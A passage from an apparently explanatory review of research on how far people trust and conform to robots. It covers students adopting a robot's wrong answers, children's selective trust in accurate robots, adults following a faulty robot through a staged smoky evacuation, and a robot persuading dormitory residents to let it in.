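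It is also unclear how many students really changed their minds. Just after the session, the persuaded students rated the robot's knowledge of maths higher than they had at the start, and those who resisted rated it lower. When the researchers asked a similar question about ten minutes later, most of the gap between the two groups had closed, although nobody had yet told the students that the robot was wrong. González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest that the students had been justifying their choices to themselves. Some may have agreed just to stop arguing.

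The same team got a similar result with a larger group. González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2025), in *Sense and Sensibility*, had 40 students (average age 17.7) judge eight true-or-false statements about electric circuits. A robot, this time without a human operator, asked for each student's answer, argued for its own and then asked for a final answer. It was right on six statements and wrong on the two easiest. On those two, students first gave the right answer 45 times and switched to the robot's wrong answer in 34 of those cases.

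They were almost as ready to follow it when it was wrong as when it was right. They gave up their own answer in 76% of disagreements when the robot was wrong and 88% when it was right, a difference that was not statistically significant. The consequences were very different:

| Students' correct answers | Before the robot's arguments | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robot right (240 answers) | 61% | 95% |
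| Robot wrong (80 answers) | 56% | 14% |
| All statements (320 answers) | 60% | 75% |

The students ended up exactly as accurate as the robot, which was right on 75% of the statements. Following it improved their overall score but left them with little protection against its mistakes, even on the easiest questions. This experiment also lacked a group who reconsidered their answers without a robot, but the researchers compared the results with what an earlier test predicted for each student. The changes were too large for ordinary variation to explain.

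In both experiments, students who used AI chatbots more were more likely to accept the robot's wrong answers. The evidence is weak because the geometry study was small and the circuits study tested many personal traits. Still, it suggests that people may not become harder to influence as they get used to machines, and may become more willing to believe a computer even while being less polite to it.

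### Copying a robot's odd gestures

Children don't follow robots in everything. Pusceddu, Cocchella and colleagues (2025), in *Who will you imitate?*, tested 72 children aged nine to 14 in groups of four at an Italian school. A Nao robot stood on a desk in front of each group and led a game in which everyone mimed four actions to a popular song. It mimed waving and driving in the normal way, but flying and celebrating in odd ways. To mime flying, it held its arms out and tilted like a gliding plane, whereas most children flapped.

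The children first performed each action without seeing the robot's version. For the two odd gestures, 21.5% of these performances differed from the normal style. The share rose to 43.8% after the children had seen the robot, so its example seems to have had some effect. But they still performed the gestures normally more than half the time, even though the robot had set the rules and was leading the game.

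Other children seemed to matter more than the robot's position as leader. Ten of the groups had one child who usually moved first. The others copied the robot's odd gesture 71% of the time when that child copied it, but only 25% of the time when that child did not. The first child may have influenced the others, or friends may have had similar habits. If it was influence, one child could make the others more likely to follow a robot by following it, or less likely by ignoring it, much as one truthful partner made Asch's subjects less likely to conform.

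The experiment is only loosely related to conformity about facts, because miming a bird has no right answer and copying a robot's silly gesture in a game may just be fun. The researchers also had no comparison group that repeated the game without seeing the robot's version. The children had been learning to program a Nao, which may have made them less impressed by it. In an earlier experiment by the same team, groups of children aged nine to 13 played a strategy game with a robot that gave both good and bad advice. They rarely changed their strategy because of its advice, especially after the robot had made mistakes.

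### Age or the kind of influence

Age alone doesn't explain these results well. Children aged seven to nine conformed on some line judgments, but older children mostly ignored a robot's odd gestures. Many students aged 16 and 17 gave up correct answers. Adults resisted robots on easy line judgments but followed them in some ambiguous tasks and took more risks when a robot encouraged them.

The kind of influence explains more of the pattern. Robots seem to have limited power to make adults say something they can see is false. They have more power when people are unsure of the answer and have some reason to think the robot knows it. The adults in Plymouth could see the lines clearly and thought the robots were faulty. The Swedish students were less sure of themselves, and their robot gave reasons.

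Age may still matter because it affects both conditions. Young children are unsure about more things and may be more willing to believe that a robot is knowledgeable. They also feel social pressure, at least from people. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* describes work by Haun and Tomasello in which children as young as four conformed more when they answered aloud than when they pointed in private. In another experiment, by Corriveau and Harris, children repeated an adult majority's wrong answer about which line was longest, but then relied on what they saw when they needed the longest piece to build a bridge for a toy rabbit.

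A version of Vollmer's experiment could test this explanation. Researchers could give children lines that they almost never misjudge alone, and let half of them answer where the robots can't hear. If the children still conformed in public but not in private, they would be yielding to social pressure. If they stopped conforming altogether, their uncertainty about the harder lines would be the more likely cause. A matching group of adults would need lines hard enough to produce as many errors as the children made.

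If uncertainty matters more than age, the finding that adults resist robots is weak evidence that older people who can't check what a robot tells them will resist too. Their position is more like the Swedish students' than the Plymouth adults'. This is an inference, because none of these experiments tested isolated older adults or people with cognitive impairment.

### Robots and screens

Most of these experiments can't show whether a robot's body matters, because they didn't compare the robot with the same speaker on a screen. Hertz and Wiese's results suggest that a body adds little influence when people are looking for information, since computers influenced them about as much as robots did. A chatbot on a tablet might therefore mislead an unsure child about a fact as easily as a robot would.

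A robot's body may matter more when the aim is to get someone to act. In *Sense and Sensibility*, González-Oliveras and colleagues cite two experiments on different forms of robot. They report positive effects on compliance in a study by Bainbridge and colleagues (2011), which compared robots in the room with agents on video, and on conformity in a study with children by Kennedy and colleagues (2015). However, they warn that neither design generalises well beyond the experiment.

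Hanoch wanted to know whether on-screen characters could encourage risk as his robot had. Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2023), in *Virtual agents and risk-taking behavior in adolescence*, tested this with 113 teenagers, most of them about 17. Each played the balloon game alone and with an on-screen character that looked either human or robotic. For about half of them, the character urged them to take risks, and they pressed the key almost as often with it (1,202 times on average) as alone (1,204). For the rest, the character urged caution, and their average fell from 1,158 alone to 1,042 with the character. Whether the character looked human or robotic made no difference.

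The two experiments cannot establish whether only a physical robot can encourage players to take more risks, because they also differed in the players' ages and in their design. Hanoch compared separate groups, whereas Di Dio's teenagers each played both alone and with a character. Di Dio and colleagues suggest that teenagers playing alone were still exploring how far they could inflate the balloon, which could have hidden any effect of encouragement. Their results do show that a character without a physical body can make teenagers more careful.

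*Tactile interaction with a robot leads to increased risk-taking* (2022) used the same balloon game with a small humanoid robot that encouraged people to take risks, and found that they took more risks when they had physical contact with it. This could matter for companion robots, which people often hold or stroke. A screen can't offer that contact, but it also differs from a robot in several other ways, so a fair test would have the same character give the same advice in both forms, to children or older adults who are likely to own a companion robot.

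## Whether young children can tell a reliable robot from an unreliable one

The Plymouth children who sat with three robots sometimes repeated the robots' wrong answers, but nobody had shown them beforehand whether the robots were good at the task. Developmental psychologists have a standard procedure that gives children this evidence first. In experiments that use it, children as young as three often take a robot's past mistakes into account, and five-year-olds side with an accurate robot against an inaccurate adult.

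### The selective-trust procedure

The procedure begins with a history phase, in which an informant names objects the child already knows. An accurate informant calls a ball a ball, while an inaccurate one calls it a shoe. In the test phase, the same informant gives an invented name, such as "dax" or "fep", to something the child has probably never seen, like the top of a turkey baster. The child can't check this name, so her best evidence is the informant's record. If children accept new names more often from accurate informants than from inaccurate ones, they show selective trust.

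Some researchers give each child a single informant and record whether she accepts the new names it gives objects. Others show her two informants who disagree and ask whose name is right. Before either informant names the object, these researchers may also ask which one she would go to for help. A child who guesses at random will side with each informant about half the time. If she prefers one, that doesn't show she would have rejected the other had it been alone, so the single-informant version is closer to the situation of a child at home with one talking toy.

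### One informant at a time

Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, tested 120 Singaporean children aged three to five. Each child watched a Nao robot or a woman name familiar objects, either accurately or inaccurately. Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans* adds that the woman matched her movements to the robot's, and that a separate experimenter sat beside the child and asked the questions so the child wouldn't feel pressure to agree with the informant.

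In Li and Yow's study, children of all ages trusted the accurate robot about as much as the accurate woman. Children above the median age, about four years and seven months, distrusted the inaccurate robot and the inaccurate woman to a similar degree, but the younger half trusted the inaccurate woman more than the inaccurate robot.

The younger children were therefore too forgiving of the adult but not of the robot. In an earlier abstract, *Do children really have a trust bias?*, Li and Yow connect this with young children's known tendency to believe what people tell them, regardless of how accurate those people have been. Their results suggest that children don't readily extend this tendency to robots.

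The children took part in 2017 and 2018, before toys could hold open-ended conversations. Asia Research News suggests that children who have more contact with smart machines may come to see robots as more knowledgeable. But a more recent experiment found a similar pattern. In *Living in a digital ecology*, Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025) assigned 180 Chinese preschoolers, just over four years old on average, to an accurate or inaccurate robot, voice assistant or person. The children judged robots and voice assistants by their past accuracy, but generally trusted even people who had been wrong.

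### An accurate robot against an inaccurate person

Children may find it harder to trust the more accurate source when that source is a robot and the other is a person. Baumann, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested this with Canadian three- and five-year-olds in *People Do Not Always Know Best*. According to *Preschoolers prefer to learn from a competent robot than an incompetent human* (2023), the children joined a Zoom call and watched a video of a Nao robot sitting beside a young woman. The robot named familiar objects correctly, while the woman called a car a book and a cup a dog. Both then gave invented names to unfamiliar objects, such as a roll of twine.

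The five-year-olds chose the robot's names significantly more often than the woman's, while the three-year-olds chose each about equally often. Baumann and colleagues repeated the experiment with new groups of children and Cozmo, a small truck-shaped robot, and found the same pattern, so the robot's shape seemed to make little difference.

When asked what was inside Nao, the five-year-olds correctly chose mechanical parts over biological ones, so they were not mistaking it for a kind of person. The three-year-olds chose mechanical and biological parts about equally.

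In both experiments the robot was always the accurate informant, so five-year-olds could have given the same answers simply because they liked robots. *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?* (Stower, Kappas and Sommer, 2024) varied which informant was accurate. Parents guided their children, aged three to six, through an online session with videos of a human and a robot. The researchers recruited 118 children and analysed data from 111. Some children saw an accurate robot and an inaccurate human, some saw the reverse, and some saw two accurate informants.

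Children preferred names from whichever informant had been accurate, so a liking for robots can't fully explain the results. It may explain some of them, because children leaned toward the robot when both had been accurate. Dolan (2024), in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, reports that younger children preferred the robot more strongly and older ones increasingly favoured the human.

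This age trend conflicts with other results. In *Shall I Trust You?*, Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020) had 94 Italian children aged three to nine play a guessing game in person with a Nao robot and with a human. The partner guessed which of two boxes hid a doll, and then the child guessed. The researchers had the partner guess correctly until the child had followed three guesses in a row, then incorrectly until the child stopped following, then correctly again.

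Overall, children followed the robot about as readily as the human. With either partner, they took about one round longer to start following again after the errors than at the beginning. After the researchers adjusted for how well children understood other people's beliefs, three-year-olds tended to trust the human more and seven-year-olds the robot. This age trend is roughly the opposite of the one Dolan describes.

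The difference could come from the children's ages, the live game or the novelty of seeing a robot on video. It is too early to say whether children trust robots more or less as they grow up. There is stronger evidence that they give accuracy more weight by about age five, at least when choosing between a robot and a person.

### Whether the robot must seem to have a mind

Three-year-olds can choose the more accurate of two robots. *What makes a good robot teacher?* (Young, 2020) describes an experiment by Brink and Wellman in which 60 three-year-olds watched videos of two Nao robots, one purple and one orange. One correctly named objects such as a hairbrush and a teddy bear, and the other got them all wrong. The children preferred to learn new names from the accurate robot. This preference was stronger among children who believed more firmly that the robots could think and decide for themselves.

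Brink and Wellman then showed 47 other three-year-olds two faceless machines that looked a bit like plastic sea urchins. The machines used the same robotic voice, but a hand pulled a string to make them talk. The children recognised which machine had been accurate, but did not consistently use that knowledge to decide which one to trust when the machines named new objects.

It is unclear which difference between the robots and the machines mattered. The robots had faces and limbs and, unlike the machines, interacted with a woman in the video. A body can't be essential, because Geng and colleagues' preschoolers judged voice assistants by their accuracy. In that experiment, children's beliefs about whether an informant had agency, meaning it could act and think for itself, helped explain how much they trusted both voice assistants and people.

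Pointing lets researchers test younger children without relying on words. *Do preschoolers trust a competent robot pointer?* (2024) describes an experiment in which a robot pointed at a toy in a transparent box while a human pointed at an empty one. When both later pointed at opaque boxes, three-year-olds asked the robot for help more often than they asked the human.

A child who asks a robot for help may still not accept its answer. In a May 2026 conference poster, *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann reported two studies of informants that used gestures instead of speech. Three-year-olds were sensitive to accuracy but hesitated to side with an accurate robot over an inaccurate human. Five-year-olds sided with accurate robots even though the robots showed little sign of agency. Together with the Cozmo result, this suggests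 that by age five, a robot's record of accuracy can outweigh its lack of human qualities.

### Trusting a robot's competence and liking it

A child can like a robot without believing what it says. *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots* (Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2021) treats three attitudes separately. Competency trust is the belief that the robot is capable or reliable. Social trust is the belief that it will keep its word, which researchers usually measure by whether children share secrets or personal information with it. Liking includes wanting the robot as a friend.

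They found 20 studies with 52 measured effects and analysed the 36 that concerned features of the robot. Each effect is the difference in scores between a more human-like condition and a more robot-like one. The table gives the average difference in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals. A positive number means a higher score in the more human-like condition.

| Attitude | Effects | Average difference |
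|---|---|---|
| Competency trust, analysed alone | 12 | +0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41) |
| Competency trust, analysed with social trust | 12 | −0.26 (−0.45 to −0.07) |
| Social trust, analysed alone | 14 | +0.18 (−0.02 to 0.38) |
| Liking, analysed with social trust | 10 | −0.54 (−1.00 to −0.09) |

The researchers concluded tentatively that human-like features reduce trust in a robot's competence. The evidence is weak because the same 12 effects were in the opposite direction when analysed alone, and because most of the studies were very small. A study comparing two groups would need roughly 500 children in each to have a good chance of detecting an average effect of this size.

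The result for liking looks firmer, but its "human-like" category included actual people as well as more human-like robots. Children liked robots much more than people in the two effects that compared them, and a single comparison of robot bodies also favoured the more robot-like one. The four effects for more human-like behaviour showed almost no difference in liking (+0.10). The meta-analysis therefore doesn't show that children will like a toy less if it acts more warmly.

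When the researchers analysed competency trust alone, children trusted robots more after the robots had made mistakes, which seems to contradict the selective-trust experiments. But this result rests on only three effects, and the increase was small and not statistically significant in the combined analysis. The meta-analysis also left out studies in which children only watched videos, a common format for selective-trust experiments.

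More recent work supports the distinction between competence and liking. Children in the 2024 online study tended to prefer the robot socially, and they were more likely to say an unreliable human had acted on purpose than to say this of an unreliable robot. Stower and colleagues concluded that a mistake does not necessarily make children less keen to interact with a robot. A child might learn to doubt what a robot says but still want its company or tell it a secret.

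The way adults describe a robot can also affect whether children trust it. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed six- to nine-year-olds pictures of Nao robots that differed only in colour and described each as having different abilities. In their first study, children rated the robot described as able to feel emotions as the nicest. In a later study, they trusted a robot described as able to understand and remember things more than the emotional one on factual questions, but not in a social task. The children had no information about how accurate the robots had been, so a parent's or seller's description could influence a child's trust before the robot has answered any questions.

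### Why children who track accuracy may still conform

The Plymouth children were seven to nine, older than most children in selective-trust experiments, so they were probably old enough to notice errors. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* describes a word-guessing game in which 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults played with either a robot or a human. The partner gave a run of correct answers, then a run of wrong ones. Older children were less trusting than younger children and adults, and became even more sceptical after the errors.

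The tasks differ in several ways that could explain why children discount an unreliable robot in selective-trust experiments but sometimes copy one in the Plymouth study. In Plymouth, three robots gave the same answer, so a child who disagreed did so alone. Selective-trust experiments use either one informant or two who contradict each other, and with two, the child agrees with one of them whichever name they pick. In Asch's experiments with adults, one truthful partner greatly reduced conformity, and a single opponent had little effect.

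In selective-trust experiments, children also see the informant make obvious mistakes about familiar objects before the test begins. Children in the Plymouth study had not seen the robots make such mistakes beforehand, and the robots were right on a third of the trials. The children could have learned to distrust the robots during the task, but only by recognising wrong answers about lines that they sometimes misjudged themselves.

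Finally, the Plymouth children answered aloud in front of the robots. In Li and Yow's experiment, the child answered a separate experimenter, and in the online experiments the informants were recordings. Both arrangements weaken the social pressure to agree. Corriveau and Harris's bridge-building experiment suggested that even when children give in to that pressure, they may not believe what they say.

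No experiment with robots has yet varied these three conditions separately, so their relative importance is unknown. Researchers could start by having three robots misname familiar objects before the line task, to see whether children still copied the robots' answers.

Geiskkovitch, Thiessen and colleagues (2019), in *What? That's Not a Chair!*, tested 17 children aged three to five with two Nao robots at a daycare centre in Winnipeg. One robot named familiar objects correctly and the other did not. Each robot then used the same invented word for a different object, and the experimenter asked the child for the object with that name. Children chose the accurate robot's object 71% of the time. However, doubting a robot's words may not stop a child from following its instructions.

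The robots also disagreed twice about where to put a basket of toys. The children split almost evenly the first time, but the second time 13 of the 17 chose the place suggested by the robot that had made the mistakes. Neither preference was statistically significant, and the robots looked and sounded alike, so some children may have forgotten which was which. It may also be reasonable to ignore a robot's naming errors when deciding where a basket goes. Still, the experiment provided no evidence that the errors made children less willing to do what the robot said.

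### Errors a child cannot detect

Selective trust depends on the child noticing mistakes. The experiments make this easy, because even a three-year-old knows that a ball isn't a shoe. A child might not notice a real robot's mistakes if it names familiar objects correctly but is wrong about things the child knows nothing about.

Suppose an AI toy answers 100 questions from a four-year-old. Fifty are about things she knows, such as colours and farm animals, and it gets them all right. The other 50 are about things she can't check, such as which berries are safe to eat, and it gets ten wrong. She notices none of these mistakes, so the toy seems to have a perfect record, and the better she is at tracking accuracy, the more confident she will be in the ten wrong answers.

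Children may trust a robot less if someone tells them about its mistakes. The 2021 meta-analysis describes an experiment in an Austrian shopping mall, where Weiss and colleagues had a robot give young people aged 6 to 17 a hint during a game. When the participants later learned that the hint was wrong, they found the robot significantly less credible. Without that feedback, they might have kept believing it. The meta-analysis also cites work by Zguda and colleagues suggesting that some children don't notice a robot's malfunction or don't care about it.

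Children may also trust a robot for reasons other than its accuracy. Stower and colleagues cite an experiment by Breazeal and colleagues in which preschoolers trusted a robot more when its behaviour was better timed to what the other person was doing. Good timing makes conversation pleasant but is not evidence that the robot's answers are correct.

A record of correct answers can mislead. In Di Dio and colleagues' guessing game, neither partner could see where the doll was, so a run of correct guesses should have looked like luck. Children who understood more about what others can know were less inclined to follow either partner, although this may partly reflect their age. To judge a robot well, a child needs some idea of how it could know the answer, as well as how often it has been right.

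*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) cites research showing that children often overestimate how knowledgeable and reliable conversational agents are, especially when the systems are less open about their limits. It also describes a study by Van Brummelen and colleagues in which children's trust changed most when they learned where an agent got its information. Knowing the source could help a child decide which kinds of questions to trust a robot with, but she would still need an adult or another reliable source to find out that a particular answer was wrong.

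## Whether people follow a faulty robot in an emergency

People in an emergency have less time to weigh a robot's mistakes than children in selective-trust experiments, and they can be harmed if they trust it wrongly, whereas the children risk nothing. In the best-known experiment on robots in emergencies, all 26 adults in the main test followed a robot through a smoky building towards an exit they had never used, even though half of them had just watched it lose its way.

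### The smoke experiment

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, staged a fire in a building on the Georgia Tech campus. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that most of the volunteers were college students. Without mentioning a fire, the researchers told the volunteers that they would follow a robot to a conference room and read an article there, and that the study was also testing how well the robot could guide people, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

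The robot had a red base on four wheels, a sign reading "Emergency Guide Robot" and two arms with lighted wands. A hidden researcher controlled it. Wagner's slides, *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, show that it guided 13 people efficiently and 13 by a roundabout route. On the roundabout route, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

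Each participant then filled in a survey and read a magazine article with the door closed. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participant opened the door, the robot was standing in the smoke with its lights on, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. The participant had not seen this exit before, and it had no exit sign, unlike the door they had come in by.

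All 26 followed the robot. The exact 95% confidence interval for the rate among similar people has a lower limit of 87%. For the 13 who had seen the robot get lost, the lower limit is 75%. Engadget's *humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) reports that four more people are left out of these figures, two who never left the room and two whom the researchers removed from the study. If the two who stayed are counted as not following, the result is 26 out of 28, with a lower limit of about 76.5%.

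Following the robot was less clearly a mistake, since in the main test it was pointing to a real way out. A reader commenting on Schneier's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016) also objected that finding conference rooms is not an emergency robot's main job, so doing it badly may be weak evidence of how well it can lead people out of a fire. The objection is partly fair, but both jobs require the robot to find its way around the same building, and it had just failed to do that.

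### When the robot failed during the fire

The researchers also tested 16 other people with more serious robot failures. Robinette gave combined results for all 42 participants in an NPR interview, published by WUSF as *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016). Thirty-seven followed the robot, two stood beside it and went to neither exit, and three went to the front door and asked the experimenter what was happening. All 26 people in the main test had followed the robot, so 11 of the other 16 did.

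Wagner's slides list three extra conditions:

- **Broken robot.** The robot stopped moving before the emergency, and an experimenter told participants that it had broken down. The totals imply that five people were in this group.
- **Immobilised robot.** Five people had a robot that could not move.
- **Incorrect guidance.** The robot pointed six people towards a dark room with no visible exit and furniture blocking the way.

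Some people followed the robot even after hearing that it had broken down. The only way the researchers found to deter people was to have the robot make mistakes during the emergency itself. Participants therefore seem to have noticed what the robot was doing then, but given little weight to what it had done a few minutes earlier.

The dark room is the clearest case of over-trust, because the robot pointed away from an available safe exit. Most of the six people did not leave the way they had come in, though they did not necessarily enter the dark room. Some participants waited beside the robot, which would also be dangerous in a real fire. Six people are too few to give a useful rate. If exactly four of them failed to leave safely, the true rate could be anywhere from 22% to 96%.

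### Virtual evacuations

People are more willing to stop following a robot on a computer screen than a physical one. For *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, Robinette and Howard (2012) had 15 male students escape from a virtual shopping mall seven times, including six times with a robot. Five students followed the robot every time. Four said they stopped trusting it when it passed a clearly marked exit on the way to one further off, which is close to what the real robot did in the smoke experiment. Six said they followed the robot only until they knew the mall better, then took whichever route seemed fastest.

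Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested the effect of failure more directly in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017). Adults recruited online had to find their way out of two virtual mazes, and chose before each one whether to use a robot guide. In one experiment they could lose a $1 bonus if they were slow, and in the other they had 60 seconds to "survive" an emergency. The robot led them straight out, took a long way round or stopped somewhere with no exit in sight. The researchers compared the second choices of people who had used the robot the first time.

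| | Bonus at stake | Simulated survival at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Used the robot in the first maze | 85% of 106 people | 70% of 129 people |
| Used it again after it did well | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Used it again after it failed | 42 of 60 | about half of 60 |

After the robot failed, the share of people who said they trusted it fell by 53% in both experiments. In the bonus experiment, many people still used the robot again, some out of curiosity and others because they thought a poor guide was better than none. When simulated survival was at stake, people's choices matched their stated trust more closely.

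These results show how people respond to failures they can recognise. In pilot tests, the researchers tried a robot that searched the whole building except the place where the exit was, then started again. Some people followed it for more than 15 minutes. Another robot kept running into a wall, and participants did not understand that it had failed. The researchers dropped these designs, but a robot in someone's home could easily fail in ways that are just as hard to spot.

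In a later virtual experiment, closer to the smoke experiment, a robot first guided people to a meeting room, with or without mistakes, and then offered to lead them out when an emergency began. Some people also saw a crowd running the other way. The researchers compared a robot that led people all the way to the exit with a series of robots that each pointed them towards the next. The table shows how many people followed the robots' guidance, as reported in Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021).

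| What people had seen | One robot leads all the way | Robots point the way in turn |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | under 12% | 3% |

An earlier mistake by the robot reduced the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points when there was no crowd, and by at least 33 points when a crowd was going the other way. People seem to have been more willing to act on their doubts about the robot when others were ignoring it. In the smoke experiment, everyone had to decide alone.

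### Why the real and virtual results differ

In the mazes, the robot failed to find an exit and then offered to find another, while in the smoke experiment, held in a real building, it made its mistakes on the way to a conference room. This difference supports the objection from Schneier's reader, who wanted researchers to make both situations emergencies. When they did so in the virtual survival experiment, about half the participants stopped using the robot.

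But the task can't be the whole explanation. In the later virtual experiment, the robot also got lost on the way to a meeting room, and only 60% of people followed it afterwards. Even the lower limit for the equivalent group in the smoke experiment was higher, at 75%.

The choice was also different. In the mazes, people were asked whether they wanted a robot after reading that about half of people survived without one. In the smoke experiment, participants opened the door to find a robot already lit up and pointing, without having been asked if they wanted one, so ignoring it meant deciding against the most obvious instruction in sight.

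The smoke experiment was too small to rule out that the robot's earlier mistakes had a modest effect. If getting lost had cut the true rate of following from 100% to 85%, as large a drop as in the virtual building, there would still have been about a 12% chance that all 13 people would follow the robot. The result is therefore better evidence that most people followed the robot despite its mistakes than that the mistakes made no difference.

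### Later evacuations of real buildings

Wagner's group at Penn State has since found that most people followed a robot in another building too. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), Nayyar, Paik and colleagues describe how a robot led people one at a time to a room, where they sat down to read. Four minutes later, a smoke alarm went off without warning and the robot gestured towards a distant, unfamiliar exit. Twelve of the 14 people followed it. Both exits had signs, so the robot was not leading people away from the only marked one.

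*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot Guided Evacuation* (2023) reports a following rate of 95% in tests with 112 people, some alone and some in groups. The 14 people may be among those 112, so the two results should not count as separate confirmations. Both show that people readily follow a robot when an alarm sounds. They are weaker evidence about whether people follow a faulty robot, because Nayyar and colleagues' robot made no deliberate mistakes when it guided people to the room.

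Wagner describes a very different result from another group, Boukas and colleagues (2015), whose physical robot persuaded only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. As of 2021, he knew of no other evacuation experiment with a physical robot outside his own research. Nearly all the evidence that people follow robots in emergencies therefore comes from one group of collaborators using similar robots, and it would be more convincing if other laboratories replicated the findings.

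### Other reasons for following

*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), from Wagner's group, maintains that the earlier work demonstrated over-trust but acknowledges that many factors were left unexplored. Several of these factors could explain the result even if people had no special trust in robots.

Participants may have followed the robot because they trusted the researchers. An experimenter had already told them to follow it once, and they could reasonably assume that a university would not let it lead them into danger. Robinette and colleagues suggested that people might also have followed to be polite, or because they thought they had to in order to complete the experiment. The robot itself may therefore have contributed less than the headline result suggests, although people would also defer to a care home's robot partly because of who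 owns it.

Participants may also have doubted that there was a fire. Wagner's slides record low scores for realism, although people did report more confusion. Anyone who didn't believe in the fire risked only a slightly longer walk by following the robot. But disbelief alone doesn't explain why they all chose the robot's exit, since people who felt safe could just as well have left by the front door. Disbelief combined with a wish to cooperate is a better explanation.

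Time pressure is another possible explanation. Georgia Tech's researchers suggested that the robot became an "authority figure" that people were more likely to trust under time pressure. Wagner argues that danger triggers fight-or-flight responses that can impair judgment. But Nayyar and colleagues cite research showing that most people leave calmly in an emergency and follow directions closely. If so, people may have followed the robot for the same reason they follow a fire warden. The virtual survival experiment also had a countdown, and about half the participants still stopped using the robot after it failed. However, a countdown on a screen is much less frightening than smoke, and nobody has compared the same real evacuation with and without time pressure.

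The most important gap is the lack of a comparison with a human guide or an ordinary sign. The robot carried a sign that lit up during the evacuation, and several participants said they followed the robot because of it. According to Wagner's slides, few participants noticed the exit sign, because they were focused on the robot. A lighted arrow on a stand might have drawn just as many people to the back door.

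The robot probably changed where people went. Evacuees usually leave by the door they came in by. Robinette and Howard describe an experiment by Benthorn in which people in an Ikea store heard an alarm through a headset and had to get out. They preferred the front of the store to closer exits with closed doors, but were more likely to use another exit if they could see outside through an open door. All 26 people in the smoke experiment went against this habit. But no comparison group faced the same smoke without a robot, so we can't tell how many people would have left the way they came in.

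*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) describes a virtual-reality experiment that addresses some of these problems. Participants first walk around a virtual university building and learn that they can leave the robot and use any exit. In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a gunman attacks. It then gives a series of bad recommendations. The last directs participants to a distant exit near the gunman, away from closer exits that others are using to escape. In a comparison group, the robot announces that it will power down, which shows what people do without its advice.

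This design makes it harder to argue that people followed the robot only because they thought they had to. The robot's advice is also clearly bad, unlike the directions to a working back door. Holbrook and colleagues reported that participants took the attack seriously and behaved much as people had in earlier real-world studies, but did not say how many followed the robot. The comparison group has no human guide either, so the experiment can't show whether people would be warier of the same bad advice from a person.

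### Odd requests and a locked dormitory

A faulty robot can also get people to do strange things when there is no emergency. Salem and colleagues (2015) had a companion robot in a home ask people to throw away private letters or pour orange juice into a flower pot. According to Robinette, Howard and Wagner, people carried out the robot's odd requests despite its errors. But Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) note in *Piggybacking Robots* that Salem's participants were less likely to comply when they could not undo the action.

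That finding is relevant to companion robots because the setting was a home and the requests were small. It suggests people may notice a robot's faults and still do what it asks if little seems to be at stake. The danger is greater when someone misjudges the stakes, for example by throwing away a letter that turns out to contain a hospital appointment.

Booth and colleagues ran their study outside the laboratory, at the entrances of two Harvard dormitories. A hidden operator had a small wheeled robot ask passers-by to let it in or out. Residents had good reason to refuse, because signs at the doors told them not to let strangers in, and less than a week earlier they had received an email about thieves who followed people into buildings. In some trials, the robot carried a box of cookies and claimed to be making a delivery for a made-up company called Robot Grub.

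| Robot's request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Let me out | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Let me in | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Let me in, with cookies | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

These people had not met an experimenter or agreed to take part in a study before the robot spoke to them, so they were not trying to be good participants. Most individuals refused the plain robot, but about three quarters complied when it had a box of cookies and a company name. The Robot Grub disguise may have worked much as the "Emergency Guide Robot" sign did, by giving people a reason for the robot to be there. Neither the disguise nor the sign was evidence that the robot was safe or competent.

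In 15 trials, people mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they let it through. The way Booth and colleagues questioned people may have inflated this figure. They asked those who helped the robot what concerns they had had, and those who refused why they refused, so helpers had a direct prompt to mention a passing worry. The apparent link between suspecting a bomb and helping was also not statistically significant.

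People may be just as careless with other people. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The airport and dormitory results are not directly comparable, but they give no reason to think that a robot is better than a person at getting people to let it in.

The presence of other people also had opposite effects in the two settings. People were less likely to follow the robot when a virtual crowd ran the other way, but groups at the dormitory were much more likely than individuals to let the plain robot in. Some groups laughed and talked about how cool it was. Other people protect someone from a robot's influence only if they are sceptical of the robot themselves.

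In a more recent experiment, reported in *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), participants searched for symbols with a robot and then answered reasoning problems after seeing its recommendations. The researchers warned them that the robot was still learning and might make mistakes. The paper's subtitle, "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong", suggests that a robot's attentiveness can make up for its errors. But participants got no feedback on the puzzles, so they may not have known when the robot was wrong. The study therefore gives more reason to be cautious about attentive companions than to conclude that people ignore failures they have seen.

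### Children, frail residents and people with dementia

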